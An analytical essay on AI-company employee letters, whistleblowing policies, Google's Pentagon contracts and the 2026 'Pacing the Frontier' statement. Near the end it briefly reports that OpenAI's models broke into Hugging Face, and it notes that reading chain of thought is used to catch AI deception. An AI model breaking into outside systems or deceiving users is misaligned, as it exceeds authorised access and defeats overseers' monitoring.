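Four of the signatories worked at OpenAI when the letter came out, and all four signed anonymously, as TechRepublic noted. Another seven had already left OpenAI, of whom five signed by name (Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler) and two anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only named signatory then working at one of the companies the letter was aimed at.

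Two former employees signed anonymously, even though OpenAI could no longer fire them and had just promised not to touch their equity. They evidently didn't think this promise made it safe to use their names. They may have signed mutual non-disparagement agreements, or worried about the next share sale or their next employer.

The thirteen signatories of the June 2024 letter had very little leverage. Eight no longer worked for the company they were best placed to criticise, and the four still at OpenAI couldn't openly threaten to resign without identifying themselves. Six months earlier, the vast majority of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. He returned within five days. Those employees could withhold their labour, and many also had a financial interest in the outcome, since their shares would be worth more at a company run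 on commercial lines. The signatories of the 2024 letter had to rely on publicity, helped by endorsements from the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

### The charge of vagueness

Technology journalist Casey Newton reviewed the letter the day it appeared, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* He warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. The letter does not describe a single model, test or decision. Newton did find one specific complaint in what Kokotajlo had told The New York Times, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

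The obvious reply, which Newton acknowledged, is that the signatories were complaining about the very agreements that stopped them from giving details. OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticise it. Without that promise, Kokotajlo could tell a newspaper that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI, but his confidentiality agreement still prevented him from publishing an internal memo to prove it. So one would expect a letter from people in his position to offer many opinions with little evidence.

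Unfortunately, it is also what one would expect from people with little to reveal. In June 2024, a reader could tell the two apart only by judging the signatories. Kokotajlo had been ready to give up most of his family's wealth, but this, like Coxon's surrender of his Anthropic shares, was better evidence of sincerity than of danger.

Newton also objected that letters of this kind have "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like". Confidentiality does not excuse that omission, because writing about safe development doesn't require company secrets. He preferred a 165-page paper released the same day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. The paper laid out a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and the dangers along the way.

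A better defence of the letter on this point is that its signatories were asking for permission to speak, not proposing a way to build AI safely. Their request was specific enough to check, since a company either enforces non-disparagement agreements or doesn't. A longer text about testing and safeguards would have been more useful to Newton, but thirteen people might never have agreed on it. He still accepted their central request, writing that it seemed important for worried AI workers to be able to talk openly about what they were seeing.

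### Surfacing, decisions and law

The letter did rather little on the first of the four tests, whether outsiders learned something new. It revealed nothing new about any AI system, and Vox had already reported on the exit agreements using leaked documents. The letter did show that some current OpenAI employees were unhappy enough to sign, and that the law gave them almost no protection for reporting dangers that broke no law. Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* covered both points in The Washington Post, and the second was probably new to many readers.

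The letter fails the second test more or less by design. Its signatories did not ask any company to delay a model or end a contract. The closest thing to a disputed decision was the policy on exit agreements, which OpenAI had already reversed.

The letter did better with legislators. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for talking to regulators, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported. Saunders later testified before a Senate committee, and lawmakers drafted bills to protect AI whistleblowers. The main argument for those bills was one the signatories had made, that the law should cover dangers as well as crimes. Legislators could have acted on the scandal over the exit agreements without any letter, so the letter deserves only part of the credit, and nobody can say how much.

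That leaves the rules on employee speech, which were what the signatories had set out to change.

### What the companies adopted

Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University and has studied employee protests for years, told TechRepublic that letters like this one "don't amount to much without the support of the public". She also said she saw very little chance that large technology companies would agree to the terms and enforce them. The companies have since made several changes that resemble what the letter asked for.

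| Date | Change | Relation to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI opens an anonymous hotline | Before it |
| 23 May 2024 | OpenAI drops non-disparagement from its standard exit papers | Before it |
| July 2024 | Anthropic renounces non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements | After it, with no known link |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy | After it, but campaigners link the step to the exit agreements |
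| By January 2026 | Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework | After it, with no known link |
| January 2026 | OpenAI extends its policy to dangers that break no rule | After it, and after California passed SB 53 |
| By June 2026 | Meta is drafting a channel for reports of AI risks | After it, in wording close to SB 53's |

The company did not cite the letter as the reason for any of these changes. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a statement that its hotline already existed when the signatories wrote the letter. OpenAI was also the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), which campaigns for such publication and would have reason to celebrate an employee letter, attributed that step to the revelations about non-disparagement agreements.

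The four principles have fared very differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores company policies from 0 to 10 on a long list of standards, three of which are close to what the letter requested. The scores below use evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Safety exceptions to non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements | Anonymous reports that investigators can answer | Protection for going to the media as a last resort |
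|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so a zero can mean a bad policy or an undisclosed one. It also based its scores on written policies and the companies' own survey answers, so a company could score well for a policy it ignores. At least one score looks wrong. OpenAI got a zero for letting staff report anonymously and receive replies from investigators, but its current policy describes a hotline that allows this (OpenAI, 2026).

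The letter's call to ban gag agreements has had the most success. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the Institute in late 2025 that it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements. OpenAI also admitted that its confidentiality clauses could still limit some public disclosures. Anthropic gave up its non-disparagement clauses a month after the letter, but that was also less than two months after the Vox story, which gave any company with similar contracts good reason to drop them before a reporter found out. By contrast, the Index criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermines an otherwise reasonable set of written rules.

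Anonymous channels have spread too, though in a weaker form than the signatories wanted. OpenAI's first published policy covered AI safety concerns only where someone had broken a law or a company rule. Staff who disliked a lawful launch decision had to raise it with the team responsible (OpenAI, 2024). Since January 2026, the policy has also covered any good-faith concern that a product could cause harm, and it lists inadequate safeguards as an example. This gives a clear claim to the tester whose company released a model with flimsy safeguards, which the old wording did not.

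That is an improvement, but AIWI and the legislators behind SB 53 have a stronger claim to credit for it than the letter's signatories. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes how the group reviewed the old policy and sent its criticisms to OpenAI's leadership. AIWI judged that the new version met 8 of its 13 recommendations at least in part. OpenAI replied that it had begun the revision before the criticisms arrived. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI cites the law in its policy. Meta's draft covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase taken from the law.

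No company on the list has described a channel like the one Saunders had in mind, which would send a concern to the board, a regulator and an independent body simultaneously. OpenAI's compliance team receives hotline reports and decides whether to escalate them. Anthropic's published policy protects staff who report an AI risk to an outside safety body, but allowing a second report is less useful than sending the first one to all three. The policy also covers only breaches of Anthropic's own safety framework, so AIWI considers OpenAI's more comprehensive. Google DeepMind and Meta have internal reporting channels but had not published their full whistleblowing policies by June 2026. xAI had not published one either, though the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that xAI has said its employees may alert government agencies to imminent threats to public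 safety.

A culture of open criticism is much harder to measure, because a company can adopt the phrase without changing anything. OpenAI's policy promises to protect "robust and good faith internal discussion", but the signatories had asked for the freedom to criticise in public. The actions of staff are more informative. Two Anthropic employees publicly sided with Coxon, three researchers criticised OpenAI in an open letter after it had fired them, and Google DeepMind staff in London have complained of binding limits on what they may say. These are anecdotes, but there is little other evidence, since all nine companies in the Index scored zero for tracking how well their reporting systems work.

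Companies have resisted the last principle most, unsurprisingly, since it would require them to tolerate the publication of their secrets. Google DeepMind's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on what the company told the Institute in a survey. In the 2025 round of that survey, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all chose the answer that their policies broadly protect disclosure to outsiders when internal channels fail. The question gave journalists as an example of outsiders, but OpenAI added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Anthropic has since published its policy, and it scores zero on the Index for protecting disclosure to the media.

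OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as a form of misconduct. Only an appendix for staff in the European Union recognises that the law may protect someone who goes to the press, for instance after they have reported a breach of EU law and nobody has acted in time. The policy would treat the same disclosure by an employee in San Francisco as misconduct. The appendix is close to what the signatories asked for, but OpenAI took that provision from a 2019 EU directive.

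## Can a letter stop a contract? Google and OpenAI, 2018 to 2026

Unlike the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, Google employees have twice asked their company to reverse a decision, both times over work for the Pentagon. In 2018 Google let the disputed contract lapse, but in April 2026 it signed a new one within hours of the letter. Because the employer was the same and the complaint nearly the same, the two campaigns are about as close to an experiment as the history of AI letters gets. Both were mainly about the military use of AI, though, and a letter about an unsafe model would differ in some important ways.

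### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. In their letter, employees asked Google to leave the programme and promise never to build technology for warfare. The letter had 3,000 signatures when it became public and later about 4,000, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. Management defended the contract at first. Several employees resigned, and after two months Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

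Unusually, there is some testimony about the reason. Gizmodo reported at the time that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company. Some Pentagon officials also blamed the protests. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by the former researcher Alex Turner, quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that these officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of what its employees had done eight years earlier.

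The protest also led Google to publish a set of AI principles in June 2018, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Later that year the company dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract, a decision Turner attributes to the principles.

But on 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing a new version of Google's principles without either prohibition. He later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner says Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He objects that a principle is something you commit to beforehand, so that you can't talk yourself out of it when the benefits look large. That seems right, so the most valuable thing the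 Maven protesters won lasted less than seven years.

A smaller protest had failed in the meantime. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed an internal letter asking the lab to end its work for military organisations. They were partly worried about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud-computing agreement with the Israeli government. TIME revealed the letter that August and reported that the signatories had received no meaningful response.

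### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said even that limit could allow mass surveillance in practice, because US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system analyse it. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave the company until Friday 27 February to drop those limits.

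"We Will Not Be Divided," a letter by Google and OpenAI employees, asked their leaders to hold to the same limits. The Pentagon would have trouble punishing any of the three companies if they all refused, but a company that expected the others to give in had a reason to give in first. The letter grew from a few hundred signatures to about 900.

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. On the day of the deadline, it announced its own deal with the Pentagon and said the deal protected those limits. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and customers began to boycott ChatGPT. Sam Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

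Staff and customers revolted within days of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which group moved Altman. Google is a rough comparison. Two months later, hundreds of its employees also opposed a Pentagon deal, and Google did not apologise or promise to renegotiate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, told Nolan that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's but had attracted much less public debate. OpenAI's deal had angered far more customers, and only OpenAI backed down, which suggests that customers mattered more than staff.

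The two cases are hard to compare. OpenAI is a much smaller company, and its executives had seen nearly the whole staff threaten to leave in 2023, so 100 unhappy researchers there would probably worry management more than 100 at Google. Staff may also have helped to cause the boycott, since their public quarrel with the company gave customers a reason to look at the contract. I wouldn't put a number on the letter's effect, but the letter alone didn't stop OpenAI from signing, and the company made its concession only after customers were angry too.

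It is also unclear how much OpenAI conceded. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. But he said the company had published only a small part of the text, and other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner had spent more than two years on Google DeepMind's safety team. His essay describes, in unusual detail and with dates, an attempt to change a decision through internal channels.

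He began in January 2026, after federal officers shot two people dead during an immigration crackdown. He discovered that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and he wanted the company to stop. He decided against a petition because Google had already ignored a large one on the same issue. He also doubted that executives would care if 100 research engineers quit. He thought they would care about losing a few people who were hard to replace, and that losing Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, had publicly criticised the immigration agency, and in 2018 he had signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

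Turner wrote to Dean on 9 February. Dean suggested that he email Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, along with Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied. Turner then asked Dean to lunch, and Dean agreed to meet him a few weeks later.

Before they could meet, the Pentagon issued its ultimatum to Anthropic, and Turner shifted his campaign to opposing a similar deal at Google. He posted a warning in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He believed Google discouraged organising through large channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

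All that month, senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders would never agree to "all lawful use". He wrote a memo arguing that they would, citing the company's government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying in less serious matters. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of the managers.

He also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for what Google could offer the Pentagon instead. It would have ruled out targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-seat review body, with two seats for the cloud division. The body could hold up a deal for ten days at most. Executives could overrule it but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Turner expected Google's negotiators to demand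 concessions, so he included some less important provisions he was willing to give up.

On 17 March Turner suggested to Dean over lunch that Dean lead the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't answer. When he reminded them, one sent him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but told him not to expect a decision for months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer the senior staff's questions, and heard nothing more.

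Google signed the Pentagon deal in the last days of April. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 pm. He left on 9 June, according to his shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

Nobody rejected the proposal. Silence is a convenient way for a company to say no without an argument, because the employee keeps waiting and has no decision to appeal. Under a 30-day deadline like the one in Saunders's example, Turner could have gone public on 1 May, a few days after Google signed. During his campaign he refused to speak to journalists, even off the record, because he wanted the change to come from inside.

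This is the account of one participant, Turner, and he admits to gaps in it. He doesn't know why the policy staff stopped answering and says they may have had a legitimate reason. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least some binding terms, but Dean could have made the threat and failed. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, so the proposal could only have worked if Google had been ready to give up the contract. He mentions that an ethics review stopped Google from bidding for a drone contract, which is some evidence that the company's internal checks have an effect.

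Google, however, told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reproduces a spokeswoman's statement to The New York Times, which presented Google as one of many companies providing AI for national security. She said Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Hassabis has argued that companies must work with governments so that democratic values win out.

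### The April letter

Just before Google signed the deal, about 600 employees, including Turner, asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, places the letter after the deal. But Turner remembers signing it the weekend before, and Nolan had earlier reported that staff were signing it when news of a likely deal leaked. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures.

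The contract includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Bullock reads the contract as requiring Google to remove its own technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use that the government wants.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified work, 2026 |
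|---|---|---|
| Demand | Leave Maven and never build technology for warfare | Refuse classified Pentagon work |
| Signatories | About 4,000 | About 600 before the deal, about 1,000 a week later |
| Share of workforce | About 5% | About 0.3%, then 0.5% |
| Resignations | Several during the campaign | None known before the deal; at least three later |
| Rivals' conduct | Google could not point to rivals that had accepted the same terms | OpenAI and xAI had signed; Anthropic had refused |
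| Company response | Defended the contract, then gave way | Defended its military work in a memo |
| Outcome | Contract not renewed; a pledge that lasted until 2025 | Contract signed and still in force |

The workforce shares are rough because they compare signatures with the total staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. On this measure, the share who signed fell by about nine-tenths. Timing explains part of the drop. The Maven letter gathered names for weeks while executives were still deciding, whereas the 2026 letter appeared on the last day of the negotiation, when most of the decision had been made and a letter was unlikely to change the result.

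### Have Google's employees lost their leverage?

Current and former employees told the journalist Nolan that staff no longer have the influence they had in 2018. One of the reasons they gave is that layoffs have made people afraid for their jobs, while executives hope AI will replace engineers. Laura Nolan, a different person who resigned from Google over Maven, said that cost-cutting across the industry had weakened workers and made it harder to organise.

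This probably explains why an ordinary Google engineer would hesitate to sign, but it is less convincing for Google DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the staff, reports that the lab has had no layoffs in years and worries a great deal about losing people. Google was paying large bonuses to keep researchers, and in one week in June it lost one of the leaders of Gemini to OpenAI and a Nobel laureate to Anthropic. If being hard to replace were enough to change a contract, these researchers should have been able to change one.

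Turner had thought about why they might not. Several senior people might agree to resign if Google signs, but Pichai wouldn't need to satisfy all of them. He could offer a few of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and if some accepted, the others would no longer know who was still committed. A researcher who believes her colleagues are wavering has little reason to give up her own job. Turner therefore tried to rely on one person with enormous influence. The same problem is a reason to doubt that scarcity gives a group of employees as much power as their salaries suggest.

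Google has also made it harder for staff to find each other. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had never heard of the April letter, and that many didn't know about the contract because Google hadn't told them. If people don't know that their colleagues object, a letter can't spread the way Granovetter's model describes. But Turner still found 250 people at Google DeepMind and the company's research division in a couple of days, so the restrictions slow organisers down without stopping them. They help to explain the shortage of signatures, but not why Google ignored the ones it received.

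By April 2026 Google could argue, as it could not in 2018, that everyone else had accepted the same terms. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to "any lawful purpose", and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia made similar deals. If Google had refused, it would have lost the business without keeping AI out of the Pentagon's classified networks. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. "We Will Not Be Divided" was an attempt to prevent this situation, and it lost most of its influence once OpenAI signed.

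Google could also see from Anthropic's case what a refusal might bring. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. Google had far more government business than Anthropic and several antitrust cases to defend. In January the Pentagon had given all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", so Google couldn't wait for the dispute to pass.

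A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that staff had always got their way by making the cost of controversial projects "high enough that they are not worth it". Suppose, with invented numbers, that ignoring the staff would cost Google $300 million in lost people and bad publicity in both 2018 and 2026. If abandoning the contract costs $100 million in 2018, Google abandons it. If refusing in 2026 could cost $2 billion, because the government might cancel other work as well, Google signs. The employees have as much power in 2026 as in 2018, but agreeing to their demands has become more expensive.

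I suspect—no single cause can carry this.

The 2024 letter from Google DeepMind staff is a useful check because Google ignored it before any rival had accepted the Pentagon's new terms and before the government had punished Anthropic. Google also removed its weapons pledge a year before the ultimatum. Its leaders had therefore already become more willing to do military work, and the events of 2026 made refusing riskier. Anthropic faced a greater threat and refused, which suggests that executives' own preferences matter at least as much as the pressure staff can put on them.

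### What carries over to safety letters

The tester whose company is about to release a model with flimsy safeguards would be asking for a smaller sacrifice. Her company could delay the release without anyone else's agreement, and no government is likely to punish it for three more weeks of testing. Executives who fear that a rival will release first could still argue, as Google could, that holding back achieves nothing. But the consequences of agreeing with her would probably be closer to those of 2018 than to those of 2026.

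She would have more trouble finding signatories than the Google employees did. Anyone at Google could read about the Pentagon deal in a newspaper and decide whether it was wrong, but her colleagues can't judge the safeguards without seeing confidential test results, so only a small group could sign with authority. They would also need to act early. A company can release a model as quietly as Google signed its contract, and the signatories would then have to ask for a reversal, which is harder to grant than a delay.

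The two subjects do overlap. Turner points out that one of the main ways to catch an AI system deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Google's staff can't do this on a classified military network, and he doubts the military will have people trained to do it. None of the letters relied mainly on this argument, although it might have appealed to colleagues who had no objection to military work.

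### Resignations and a union

Few people are known to have left Google over the Pentagon deal. When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of one other, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Dean left in August, but nothing public connects his departure to the contract. In the same reshuffle, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, so within four months of the deal both executives Turner had appealed to had left their old jobs.

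In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids. In a farewell letter she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

Liguori's resignation did not end the contracts, but she also published her employment agreement, which forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to Wilkins, and one said that even if Google couldn't enforce it, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google replied that it did not enforce the restriction against former staff and had removed it for new ones, as International Business Times reported in *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*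 (2026). Existing employees wanted it removed from their contracts too. By December the company was looking at ways to amend those contracts, according to Steinhorn, who credits Liguori's campaign. Although she resigned over a military contract, she may instead change Google's rules on employee speech. Given the clause, the Future of Life Institute's score of 9 out of 10 for Google DeepMind's safety exceptions to such agreements looks generous.

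Other employees have sought a form of pressure that doesn't depend on anyone leaving. In May 2026 Google DeepMind staff in London asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to end its work for the US and Israeli militaries, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Newspapers reported that 98% voted in favour, but only members of the Communication Workers Union took part, and the union has not published their number.

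Google rejected union recognition within weeks. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain collectively "on pay, hours and holiday". It offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, starting a period of 20 working days that the two sides could extend. Reuters explained in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) that if such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise them. The Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) and predicted a ballot within months.

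The talks went badly, and by August the two sides disagreed about which employees the union would represent. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Google let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces. Ten days later, on 12 November, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. A Communication Workers Union official complained that management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". According to Bot Mutiny, Google said it had acted in good faith throughout and listened to staff on both sides.

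A ballot of 1,000 to 1,200 employees looks likely in the coming months. Unlike an open letter, it would also count the people who disagree. The organisers hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance, though she didn't think a strike was close.

Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. Google DeepMind's lawyers argue that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this view. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. Staff would therefore still have to persuade Google to discuss a right to refuse military projects.

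## What changed when AI executives signed with their staff in 2026?

Google's managers resisted the staff letters about military work. In contrast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which AI workers published on 28 July 2026. Their support removed most of the risk of signing, but it also raised doubts about whose letter it was.

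### What the signatories asked for

In the two-paragraph statement, the signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. Their one request is for the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

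They don't specify the tools. Some experts told Nolan they had in mind something like nuclear arms control, with limits that each side can check. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but commented that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means.

The list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,224 by the next, when the blogger thezvi reviewed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Willison later reported 1,324. Thezvi quotes a count from the first evening, according to which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn, and some Google signatories work outside DeepMind.

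Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, but some headlines presented this as a call for a slowdown now. ABC7 Los Angeles ran a CNN story as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) made the same mistake. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stated that the text called for neither a stop nor a pause. The difference matters politically because a plan for stopping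 AI is much harder to argue against than an actual stop.

### Why a manager couldn't have granted the request

Nothing in the statement suggests that managers had rejected a complaint, and many of the people who would have heard one signed the statement themselves. The obstacle is competition between companies, which Axios described as a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two companies each score outcomes from 0 to 4. Racing while the other slows down is worth 4, slowing down together is worth 3, racing together is worth 1, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Each company scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This means a chief executive could agree with every safety complaint her staff made and still not slow down.

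John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once staff at every company in the US and China could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

With the scores above, that wouldn't be enough, because each company would still gain by cheating even though it knew that the other preferred a joint slowdown. But suppose racing alone scores only 2, because the winner gets a system that nobody can control. Each company would then rather slow down if it expected the other to do the same, and a public list of names might create that expectation. So the value of common knowledge depends partly on how dangerous executives think the technology is, and they don't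 all agree. On the day the letter came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Tools for checking what each company does would help in either case, since they make cheating visible.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the executives who signed, "It is their company. They could just stop." They can fairly cite competition if he means stopping for a year, but it is a poor excuse for refusing smaller precautions. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its model training after its models broke into Hugging Face, without waiting for its rivals.

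### From July to December

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement when it appeared. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves, and OpenAI offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment. Representative Ted Lieu linked the letter to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch.

In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

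On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. The same day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected the idea of a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported both.

Four days later Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development. Anthropic would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they could monitor its safety practices. He also wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked possible international agreements by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree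 on, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break US law, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators and said OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver before working on safety.

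President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown the next day. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" and proposed a meeting with industry leaders. On 15 September Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he had dinner with Amodei on 27 September and still opposed a slowdown.

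Trump and Bessent argued against slowing down now, but their remarks didn't address the July signatories' narrower request. After Trump met Xi Jinping later in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026). This is closer to an international effort than anything Trump had said in public, but there is no known link between it and the letter.

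On 18 September, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying customers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These included Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

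US courts generally protect people who jointly petition the government from antitrust claims, so the July statement was probably safe. Executives take a bigger risk when they agree with each other on what their companies will do. Ordinary employees can call for a slowdown without anyone mistaking it for an agreement between their employers, which is one advantage of a letter that no executive signs.

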